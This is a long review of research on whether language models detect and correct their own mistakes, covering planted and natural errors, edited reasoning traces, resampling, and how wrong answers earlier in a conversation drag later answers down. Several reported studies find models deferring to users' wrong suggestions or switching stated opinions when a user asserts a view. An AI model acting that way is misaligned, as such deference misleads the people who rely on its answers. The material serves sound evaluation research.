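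Wu and colleagues checked whether the planted errors were realistic for multiplication. They took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step. In at least 95 of the 100, one of the draws matched the natural error exactly. The models had therefore trained on the kinds of mistakes that occur naturally, but they still missed them in the places where a model makes them unprompted. A plausible reason is that a model usually writes the step to which it assigns the highest probability, so a natural error is its best guess, and checking it relies on much the same abilities that produced it. Planted errors would then stand out because the model would not have written them. The version built on Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the same wrong step.

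This matters for Tsui's fine-tuning result, because the 76% reduction was measured on planted errors. Tsui did not test whether the fine-tuned model catches more of its own errors. Tsui's training may transfer better than that of Wu and colleagues, since its traces came from reasoning models that had corrected themselves while working, whereas Wu and colleagues placed errors by formula.

### Natural errors that the model could have rejected

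A low catch rate for natural errors could mean that commitment is rare outside the laboratory. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this by keeping only errors that ignorance could not explain. They asked questions likely to draw a wrong name, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which one model answered Hillary Clinton. They then asked the model separately where Clinton was born and kept the wrong answer only if the reply contradicted it. They put the model's original answer back at the start of its turn, let it continue, and recorded whether it withdrew the answer unprompted.

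The models rarely withdrew their wrong answers, although they had shown that they could reject every one of them. On questions that combined a profession with a birthplace, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 25.8% of its wrong answers, Qwen2.5 7B withdrew 11.2% and OLMo 2 7B withdrew 13.2%. On questions that asked for the famous child of a little-known parent, the rates were 14.8%, 2.9% and 1.5%, in the same order. So at least 74% of the errors in each test stood because of commitment or because nothing prompted the model to check.

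Some errors do go uncorrected because the model stops writing before it has a chance to withdraw them. In the first set, Llama ended its text straight after the name in 74% of cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, the share of wrong answers it withdrew rose from 25.8% to 57.4%. Adding "is" made no difference on the celebrity questions. Some of the blind spot on Tsui's trivial questions may have a similar cause, because "The answer is 3." is a complete reply and the model can stop there.

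Yang and Jia also asked whether the models registered the error but kept silent about it. They trained a probe on other question sets to separate right answers from wrong ones and applied it to the models' activations just after the name. The probe was poor at telling whether the name was right but much better at predicting whether the model would withdraw it. When the researchers shifted the activations towards "wrong", the models withdrew more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. When they shifted them towards "right", the models withdrew almost none. A model's internal state can therefore mark an answer as true as the model writes it, even though the model rejects the same answer when asked directly. For these questions, the result is evidence that the models were committed to their errors rather than keeping silent about them. It also suggests that a repair has to change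 this internal state. After fine-tuning, Llama withdrew 84.5% of its wrong answers to the first kind of question, but more than one in five of its withdrawals were of correct answers.

### Why the 2023 figures are so much higher

The separate-session test and Tsui's test gave models very different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected 67% and 87% of false claims in the separate-session test, while Tsui found low catch rates.

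In the 2023 fresh sessions, someone else had already found the doubtful claim and turned it into a one-line question with two possible answers. Tsui's models were given a whole flawed solution and had to find the error, fix it and reach the right answer. A model may be able to judge each step in isolation and still not notice which one is wrong when it sees them all together.

The errors also arose differently. The 2023 questions led models to answer before reasoning, so the models caught many of their errors on a second look, and GPT-4 avoided most of them when it reasoned first. The mathematical errors in Tsui's study come from worked solutions, where the model had already had a chance to reason. Errors that remain after reasoning are more likely to be ones the model cannot recognize.

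The models also differed, since GPT-4 was among the strongest of its day and Tsui used small open models for this part. Because all these differences occurred together, we can't tell from the studies how much of the gap each one explains. A tester can narrow down the cause on one model by collecting its natural errors and presenting each one twice, once within the whole answer in the user's turn and once as a single extracted claim in a fresh session. If the model rejects the claim but misses the error in the whole answer, it has trouble finding the error.

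### Evidence for ignorance

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an early hope for self-correction, that a model could fix its errors if asked to check its work. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the maths problems. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the known answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the maths problems and to 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions, where learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates one of the options.

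Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right. That would be ignorance, but the experiment does not separate it from commitment. The first answer stayed in the context, so a model could have kept to it out of commitment, and a request to report serious problems could have pushed a model to abandon a correct answer. The wording of the request mattered. With the best of three wordings, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on 200 maths problems fell by half a percentage point, or one problem, after two rounds. All of these models are now old, but the experiment still shows that a tester has to count the right answers a method ruins as well as the wrong ones it corrects.

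Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave small models much more help. They showed each model its own wrong reasoning together with the correct answer and asked it to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with only the hint. Because the wrong solution was no longer in the context, commitment to it could not affect the second attempt. Across eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions, the hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, and models trained to reason gained no more than the others. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Small models evidently often cannot identify their errors even when given the correct answer, though this result is little evidence about large models.

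Detecting an error, locating it and correcting it are different abilities, and Li (2026) set out to measure them separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder problems from a school maths collection. For every wrong solution, Li asked the model whether the solution was correct and, in a separate test, asked it to check the solution and fix any errors. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

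| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected in one attempt | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% [37–75] | 17% [6–35] | 20% [8–39] |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% [75–87] | 27% [20–34] | 68% [60–75] |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% [6–16] | 29% [22–37] | 61% [53–69] |

Li's main finding is that the most accurate model, DeepSeek, was the worst at correcting itself, supposedly because stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence from a single attempt is thin, since DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors and would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more. The result over three rounds is firmer because the intervals do not overlap, but the cause may be simpler than deep errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems, so it may have failed only on the hardest, and a few mistakes in the answer key would make up a sizeable share of its 30 failures.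 When the models classified their own errors, GPT-3.5 labelled 62% as calculation slips and DeepSeek 22%. This fits Li's hypothesis, but nobody checked the labels by hand.

The middle columns matter more for a tester. Claude noticed 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must have fixed some by solving the problem again without noticing the error. A correct final answer, which is what Tsui counts, therefore does not prove that the model noticed its error. GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate may be an overestimate, because Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, with no correct ones as controls.

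Li's data on localisation are indirect, because the models named the faulty step themselves and then tried again with that step as a hint. The hint lowered the correction rate from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. The paper reports that hints hurt all three models, but in its own figures DeepSeek's rate rose from 17% to 27%, again on only 30 errors. A wrong hint could easily do more harm than no hint, so these results do not show what a correct hint would do.

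### How to read a set of results

For each error, a tester can record whether the model corrects it when it appears in the model's own turn and when it appears in the user's turn, and whether the model rejects the extracted claim in a fresh session.

| Own turn | User's turn | Extracted claim | Most likely reading | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Corrected | Rejected | Commitment | Move the text out of the model's turn, or prompt a recheck |
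| Missed | Missed | Rejected | The model cannot find the error in the whole answer, or it defers to the user | Point to the right step; attribute the answer to a third person |
| Missed | Missed | Accepted | Ignorance | A calculation, a source or a stronger model |
| Corrected | Missed | Rejected | Deference to the user | Remove the attribution and ask again |
| Corrected | Corrected | Rejected | Neither, for errors of this kind | Repeat the test with natural errors |

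A single error can fit any row by chance, so the pattern has to hold over many errors. As in the separate-session test, each error also needs a matching item with a correct answer, to rule out a habit of contradicting users.

With natural errors, the own-turn column is always "missed", so the tester needs a different comparison, such as having the model solve the same problems again in a fresh session without its earlier answers. Suppose it gets 6 of 100 right in the fresh session and 9 of 100 when it sees its old answer in the user's turn. Only the extra 3 are evidence that it noticed an error, and with 100 errors a difference of 3 could easily be chance. The strongest models are also the most expensive to test because they make so few errors. A model that answers 94% of the questions correctly makes about 6 errors per 100, so collecting 200 errors takes more than 3,300 questions, unless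 the tester uses harder ones. On harder questions, more of the errors come from ignorance, so a low catch rate is weak evidence about how the model treats its own mistakes on easier work.

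## Measuring recovery from an error inside a reasoning trace

Most of the models in Tsui's tests wrote no reasoning trace, so they had little chance to catch a mistake before it became the answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, many of them to check earlier steps. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how well this checking protects the final answer. They stopped models partway through traces that had led to correct answers, altered the text and let the models continue.

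### How to cut and alter a trace

The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model solve a problem, and keep the trace if the answer is right.
2. Split the trace into steps at the blank lines. The position of step i is tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) ÷ (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|), where |R| is the length of a step in characters. Cut the trace at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
3. Alter the text before the cut in one of seven ways.
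4. Let the same model continue from the altered text eight times.
5. Count the right final answers. If at least five of the eight are right, the model is *majority-robust* on that problem.

| Alteration | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Correct step | Added one valid step written by another model |
| Rewriting | Reworded the whole trace up to the cut and kept its content |
| Random characters | Scattered characters through the last step until they made up a third of it |
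| Unrelated text | Replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| False step | Added a plausible but wrong step |
| Invented fact | Added a false mathematical statement that looked useful |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the start of a reasoning trace on another subject |

Only the false step and the invented fact are planted errors in the sense used here. The other five alterations test how distraction or a change of style affects a model.

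The researchers ran nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Each problem gave 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 continuations per model. They kept only problems that every model had already solved, so that a wrong answer would result from the alteration rather than the problem's difficulty.

Five correct out of eight is a lenient threshold. If each continuation independently had an 80% chance of being right, a model would pass on 94% of problems, and with a 90% chance it would pass on 99.5%. A model can get one continuation in ten wrong and still have a near-perfect score for majority robustness. The paper also uses a stricter measure that requires all eight answers to be right. A model with a 90% chance per continuation would pass that on only 43% of problems.

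### How often the models recovered

Von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect majority robustness in most cases across all three subjects. Their appendix gives average scores, which appear to be the share of continuations that ended in the right answer. The table shows these scores for mathematics, with the trace cut at either 10% or 90% of its length.

| Model | Correct step | False step | Unrelated reasoning |
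|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% → 96.2% | 81.6% → 93.3% | 82.5% → 87.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% → 99.2% | 91.7% → 99.0% | 90.5% → 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% → 99.8% | 98.8% → 99.7% | 91.8% → 98.8% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% → 99.8% | 99.3% → 99.7% | 48.7% → 80.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% → 98.9% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 96.6% → 87.7% |

The smallest model recovered least often, and early alterations did more damage in most cases, but the results for correct steps show that the inserted errors explain little of either pattern. With the cut at 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 15% of its continuations wrong after a correct step. A false step in the same place raised that error rate by only 3.5 points. The test included only problems that each model had answered correctly at least once, and a small model can do that on a problem it often gets wrong. After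 an early cut, it also has most of the solution left to write, so it has more chances to make its own mistakes. A tester who reports only the score after a false step will mistake this unreliability for a failure to recover. The fair measure of an error's effect is the difference between the scores after a false step and after a correct one.

The large models did worst when distracted by unrelated text. When its reasoning was cut off early and followed by the start of a trace on another subject, EXAONE-Deep-32B reached the right answer less than half the time. Early disturbances are not always more harmful, though. With a Wikipedia paragraph inserted, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 84.7% for earlier cuts to 76.5% for later ones.

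Repeated errors hurt weak models more than strong ones. On the logic problems, the researchers added up to five false steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one false step to 45.6% after five. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and QwQ-32B's fell from 99.8% to 99.1%.

Recovery also made the traces longer. The median model's trace grew by 16% after a false step and 20% after an invented fact, but by 158% after a Wikipedia paragraph. Averages across the models are much higher, mostly because of Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its traces grew about fivefold after every false step, but also after every correct one, so the error did not cause that growth.

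A model can recover from an error without being able to locate it. The researchers also tested the models on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which a model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44% of cases, while the newer reasoning models QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o3 found it in 90% and 91%. Llama-Nemotron-8B found it in only 27%, yet it reached the right answer more than 98% of the time after a false step in its own mathematics traces. The two tests use different problems, but the gap is wide, and it agrees with Li's finding that models often correct an answer without detecting the mistake.

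Some of the planted errors may have been correct steps. The paper illustrates its method with a puzzle about a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. In the paper's example of a false step, the new number is 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, which is true and leads straight to the answer, 64. The researchers describe checks on the rewritten traces but none on the false steps, so the scores after a false step may be somewhat too high. Anyone who repeats the test with model-written errors should confirm that each one is false.

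### Doubt words and the effect of rewriting

The models often reacted to an alteration with a phrase such as "Wait, no" or "Did I set up the equations right?". To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an alteration expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. Its labels agreed well with those of four human annotators on 400 test sentences. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after distractions and planted errors, rose least after harmless changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer.

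Models also doubt correct text. When the researchers added a valid step from another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and confirmed the step with an example. A doubt word such as "wait" starts a check, which can either find an error or confirm the text.

Rewriting had the opposite effect. The researchers asked a non-reasoning model to paraphrase the trace up to the cut without losing any information. The rewritten text was cleaner, and only 6.8% of its sentences expressed doubt. The reasoning models continued just as confidently, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. In seven of the nine models, the traces also became 22% to 62% shorter. Rewriting lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, even though the text contained no planted error, but accuracy stayed high overall.

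The researchers conclude that doubt is a central means of recovery, and that models lose some of their ability to recover when a rewrite removes the hedges. But rewriting also replaces everything before the cut, whereas the other alterations change only the last step or add one. In samples of 100, GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the rewritten mathematics traces and 92% of the logic traces equivalent to the originals, so some rewrites lost content as well as hedges. A cleaner experiment would remove only the doubt words.

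The paper comes closest to this by adding the word "Wait" after an alteration, the same prompt that helped models without a reasoning trace in Tsui's tests. On the logic problems, "Wait" raised majority robustness after rewriting by 3.0 points with the cut at 10% and by 0.2 points with the cut at 90%. After unrelated reasoning it helped far more, by 20.5 points at the earliest cut. After a false step it added less than one point, since these models already recovered from nearly all of them. "Wait" is therefore most useful when a model's reasoning has moved away from the problem, and the experiment gives little reason to expect it to help much after a single false step.

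These results matter when people clean up a trace before a model rereads it, or when an agent summarises its own work. Even an accurate summary may leave out signs that a step was uncertain.

### When someone else wrote the opening

A model may recover less easily from an opening that it did not write. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error in each opening, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the model that wrote the opening continued from it. In a second condition, all seven continued from altered openings written by one other model. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

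| Model | No alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Authorship made a large difference only for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Silver and colleagues read its answers and found that the style of the opening affected whether it began to question itself. Its training had apparently tied its ability to recover to a certain writing style. The effect of rewriting supports this, since a rewritten trace is the model's own reasoning in another model's style.

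Von Recum and colleagues got a different result when they swapped models in the middle of a trace. QwQ-32B, a later version, recovered in 97.1% to 99.3% of cases, whether it continued its own trace or that of a much smaller model. The smallest model recovered in 65% to 68% of cases, and continuing a better model's trace hardly helped it. But all the traces came from reasoning models, which write in much the same way. Together, the two experiments suggest that the style of a trace's opening affects recovery more than which model wrote it.

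The recovery rates in the table are far below those in the mathematics tests above. Silver and colleagues kept problems that some models found hard. They also planted the error in the first lines, where it can change how the model reads the question. Five of their seven models were not trained to write long traces. The researchers warn that errors written by another model may be unrealistically easy to spot. They also could not confirm that every company hosting the models really let a model continue its own text.

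Yang and colleagues (2025) also studied misleading text at the start of a trace, and found that reasoning models struggle to recover from it. Von Recum and colleagues object that this text did not come from the model's own reasoning, which makes the test more like an attack through the prompt. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how a model handles its own errors, but the test is still useful for people whose systems paste text from elsewhere into a trace.

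In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested newer and larger models, though on easy problems. They gave 13 models the first steps of the reference solution to each of 100 school mathematics problems, with and without an alteration, and asked them to finish it. A wrong result in one equation cut average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%. Accuracy fell by 58 points for Ministral 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, by 25 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 7 points for GPT-5.2, and it rose by one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 100 problems, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

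The other alterations did less harm. Adding a false equation, attributed to the author of the problem, lowered average accuracy by only 2.8 points. The correct equation stayed in the text, so the model could compare the two. Skipped steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and irrelevant extra steps by 0.4. Changing units, such as writing 9,600 seconds in place of 160 minutes, lowered it by 8.6 points, but Aravindan and Kejriwal note that many of the questions do not say which unit the answer should have. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right in another unit.

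The study also estimates that, after a wrong equation, a model ten times larger keeps 19 points more of its accuracy. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models, at 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters. Some replies also refer to "the partial solution", so the models probably treated the opening as someone else's work. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how models check another's reasoning than of how they keep to their own errors.

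### Right answers that follow wrong traces

All these tests score only the final answer, which can be right even when the trace stays wrong. This often happened with the DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested, which corrected the planted error in writing less than 6% of the time on school problems. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases on school problems and 81.9% on harder ones. Two models with the same recovery score may therefore leave very different traces. An uncorrected error is still a failure for a user who relies on the trace, such as a student or an auditor.

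The researchers considered whether the models had memorised the answers or solved the problem again after the trace. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, and when they hid the question so that the model had only the faulty trace. They attribute the pattern to an internal ability to criticise, which they looked for in the activations. For 1,000 problems, they took the average activations when the model answered correctly after a faulty trace and subtracted the average when it answered correctly without one. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised its accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

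The same direction did much less for ordinary problems, where any errors are the model's own rather than planted. Across four models and four sets of problems, adding the direction raised accuracy in seven of the sixteen combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, although Phan and colleagues, who report these figures, describe the gains as consistent. They suggest that a direction learned from arithmetic slips transfers poorly to hard problems, where the model lacks knowledge and there is no arithmetic slip to find.

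### Training a model on flawed openings

If models recover poorly, developers could train them on traces that begin with an error. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B this way on 500 competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step with one error, either a miscalculation or a reasoning mistake. Qwen3-4B continued from that step and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The control version was trained the same way but without flawed first steps.

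To test the result, the researchers built Perturbed-Math-100, which has 100 new problems, each with a flawed first step. One of these steps gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. The wrong formula gives a seven-sided polygon angles of 252 degrees, which is impossible, so a model that tried it could notice the error.

| Training | Right without a flawed opening | Right after a flawed opening |
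|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| With calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| With reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| With both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

The model trained on both kinds of error solved five more problems on the flawed set than the model given clean training, and did equally well on the ordinary set. Amjith and colleagues call the gain substantial but acknowledge that the error bars overlap. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so a lead of five problems could easily be chance. Their other claim, that clean training makes a model easier to mislead, rests on a difference of one problem.

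The results also look different when accuracy after a flawed opening is divided by ordinary accuracy. The untrained model kept 65% of its accuracy, the model trained on both kinds of error kept 59%, and the model with clean training kept 46%. By this measure the untrained model was the most robust, although it solved the fewest problems.

Qwen3-4B got 31% of the problems right here, but 93% of a similar set in the experiments by Phan and colleagues. Amjith and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens during training, which is shorter than many reasoning traces. If the same limit applied in the test, some models may have run out of tokens before they could recover. The researchers add that errors from GPT-4o-mini may not resemble those a model makes itself. A useful repeat would need several hundred problems, a token limit high enough for a full trace, and a third test set made from the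 model's own wrong openings.

### Resampling from traces that went wrong unaided

A tester can also cut natural traces short without editing them. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning models solve hard science and mathematics problems many times. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, regenerated the rest, and checked whether the same answer came back. They averaged the results over problems that a model had solved at least once and failed at least once. Each cell gives the share of right answers that came back, then the share of wrong answers that came back.

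| Model | Science olympiad problems | AIME 2025 mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% / 22.3% | 95.5% / 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% / 14.0% | 87.8% / 42.6% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% / 37.5% | 69.5% / 43.2% |

When a model rewrote the last quarter of its trace, right answers came back more often than wrong ones, for every model on every set of problems. A changed answer therefore suggests that the original may be wrong. This signal scored 0.54 to 0.80 at separating right traces from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it beat the other signals in 15 of 20 comparisons. It needs no access to the model's probabilities but, like Tsui's test, works only where the developer lets a tester write part of the model's turn.

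Iwase and colleagues use the signal to improve majority voting, in which a model answers many times and the most common answer wins. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and the model gets it right with probability π. Let r_C be the chance that a right answer comes back and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. A trace whose two answers differ gives each of them the same weight, so it cancels out, and only the traces that repeat themselves decide the vote. The right answer wins in the long run if π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, which is the same as

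π > r_W ÷ (r_C + r_W).

With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the threshold is 0.223 ÷ 0.883, or about 25%, whereas ordinary voting needs more than 50%. This is only a guide, because real problems have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between problems. In practice, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, but it did worse than ordinary voting where the model was already nearly always right.

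The changed answers do not show that the models recovered. When the models repeated 22% of their wrong answers, many of the other 78% may have changed to a different wrong answer. The first mistake may also have been in the last quarter of the trace, in which case the model restarted from text with no error in it.

On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B lost a right answer about a third of the time when it restarted from its own correct, unaltered trace. In the earlier experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models almost never lost a right answer, even after an error was planted in the trace. The models and problems differ, but the most likely explanation is that von Recum and colleagues selected problems that nine models had all solved. Near-perfect recovery on those problems is weak evidence of how well models recover on problems at the edge of their ability, where most natural errors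 occur.

### From planted errors to natural ones

A tester can learn more from a failure to recover than from a success. Suppose a model reliably solves a problem, continues correctly after a valid inserted step, and goes wrong after a false one. Ignorance of the mathematics can't explain the failure, so the false step must have caused it, through commitment or copying. If the model recovers, the tester learns only that it can get past an error it probably wouldn't have made itself. Given the results of Phan and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, it is safest to treat the recovery rate on inserted errors as an optimistic estimate of the rate on natural errors.

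More realistic planted errors would narrow the gap. Silver and colleagues propose planting wrong continuations that the model gives a high probability, which requires access to its token probabilities. Even this may not be enough, because Wu and colleagues planted errors that often matched natural ones exactly, and their models still missed the natural ones.

The direct approach combines the two kinds of experiment. The tester collects traces that ended in a wrong answer, cuts them at several points, has the model continue from each cut, and measures how often the continuations reach the right answer. The tester then compares this rate with the success rate of fresh attempts at the same problems, excluding the attempts that supplied the wrong traces. If the model solves these problems 40% of the time from scratch and 10% of the time from its wrong traces, the traces lower its success rate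 by 30 percentage points, and the rest of its failures would have happened anyway.

The cut points also help find the mistake. If continuations succeed 40% of the time from the 30% mark and 10% from the 50% mark, the damaging step probably lies between them. Eight continuations per cut are too few to show this in a single trace, because the difference would be about three correct answers versus one, which could easily be chance. With 30 or more per cut, the same difference in success rates would rarely arise by chance.

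## Deciding whether to continue a conversation that contains mistakes

A user who spots a mistake in a conversation has fewer options than a tester, who can cut a reasoning trace at any point. The user can continue and hope the model corrects the mistake, tell the model what was wrong, or start a new session with only the problem and the raw outputs, such as the error message or the data file.

Continuing the conversation keeps everything in the context, including the mistake. Correcting the mistake works only if the user knows what is wrong, and the false text stays in the context beside the correction. Starting a new conversation removes the mistake along with everything the model got right, and the user has to state the requirements again. If the model made the mistake because it lacked the right information, it will probably repeat the mistake in the new conversation.

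Huang and colleagues, who documented the UMAP setting that leaked into t-SNE code, also measured how much of a conversation a model needs. Four models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, answered later requests from real conversations with the full history and with shortened versions, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those with the full history, or better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly. About 36% of later requests needed nothing from earlier turns, but some depended on a particular reply. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote that the second one was not working, which a model cannot interpret without seeing the list. A fresh session therefore mostly needs the user's own messages and any reply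 that the next request refers to. GPT-5 compared overall quality, so the study did not measure how many factual errors each version prevented.

### What a repeated wrong answer does to the next attempt

In *Pigeonholing*, Hyunji Nam and colleagues measured how much worse a model answers when a conversation continues after a mistake. They asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as its reply, and asked the question again. Most tests included up to five of these wrong replies. In a second condition, the user asked the question once and suggested the wrong answer. They never told the model that the answer was wrong. For programming and geometry problems, the wrong answer was usually the model's most common mistake, and for multiple-choice questions it was a randomly chosen wrong option.

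The study covers ten models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The three large models answered 43 problems about the positions and intersections of shapes, 50 times each.

| Model | No wrong answer | Two wrong answers in its own turns | One wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
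| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

In relative terms, accuracy fell by an average of 37% after the model's own supposed mistakes and 39% after the user's. The 37% average includes a 64% fall for GPT-4.1 and a 6% fall for Sonnet. There were only 43 problems, so a few unusual ones could shift the result, however many times each model tried them.

In programming, accuracy fell by 36% after five wrong solutions in the model's own turns and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. Each model had its own set of 50 problems that it had failed on its first try. Accuracy on such problems starts low, so a large percentage fall can mean only a few fewer correct solutions. Stronger models have since replaced all three large models, and Sonnet's small loss on the shape problems suggests that the averages may no longer hold.

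Three of the small models took six multiple-choice tests with different numbers of wrong answers in their earlier turns. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Wrong answers in earlier turns | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 41.2% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 48.1% | 24.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 21.8% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 41.4% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

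Each additional mistake lowered the average, but the first caused 40% to 67% of the drop that five caused. If a user waits for a third or fourth bad answer before leaving the conversation, most of that drop has already happened.

The damage also depended on the questions. With five wrong answers in its turns, Qwen3-4B fell only from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science. On GPQA-D, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Nam and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem gives little protection. Their correlations support this for GPT-4.1 and several small models, but not for Sonnet and Gemini. Accuracy on a problem with wrong answers in the context correlated with accuracy without them at 0.52 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Gemini. Even with wrong answers in the context, both did best on the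 problems they could reliably solve alone.

### How much of the damage is copying

A score below chance suggests that the model leans towards the planted answer. Nam and colleagues tested this on GPQA-D by counting how many of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. Each question had four options, and the researchers picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong ones, so a model that ignored it would match it in a third of its errors, whichever wrong answers it preferred.

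After two repeats, the seven small models matched the planted answer in 45% to 87% of their errors. The range rose to 65% to 94% after five repeats and 75% to 99% after ten. The paper's text says that above 75% of wrong choices repeat the planted mistake, but that holds for all seven models only after ten repeats.

Some of these matches would have happened by chance. Let m be the share of errors that match and c the share that are copies, and assume that the remaining errors match a third of the time. Then

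m = c + (1 − c)/3, so c = (3m − 1)/2.

A match rate of 65% means that about 48% of the errors were copies, and a rate of 94% means about 91%. The low end after two repeats, a match rate of 45%, gives an estimate of 18%.

Asking the model again in the same conversation is therefore a poor check. Nam and colleagues had each small model answer 50 of the questions 50 times and measured how widely its answers spread over the options. Gemma 2 9B's answers spread less with every repeat, and after ten repeats it gave the same option every time. The spread shrank about as much when the planted answer was right, so the agreement came from the context and was not evidence that the answer was true.

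On the shape problems, a wrong answer did similar harm on average whether it appeared in the model's own turn or came from the user, and for Sonnet the user's suggestion did more. If models kept to wrong answers purely out of commitment, an answer in their own turn should do more harm, so the result fits copying better, or a mixture of copying and deference to the user. The comparison is loose because the model saw its own supposed answer two to five times and the user's only once. Tsui's blind-spot measure is better suited to separating commitment from copying.

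### Opinions and working code carry over too

Nam and colleagues also gave the three large models 56 contested claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor workers with tracking software, and allowed only "Y" or "N" as a reply. When asked repeatedly with no earlier view in the context, the models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. They switched to the opposite answer in 28% of replies when their own earlier turns contained it twice, and in 18% when the user had written once that he or she strongly believed it. Sonnet switched most often, in 40% of replies in the first case and 25% in the second. The difference might arise because the models favor views presented as their own, but the number of repeats again differs between the conditions.

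These claims have no right answer, so a switch is not an error. But it does mean that a second opinion requested in the same conversation is not independent.

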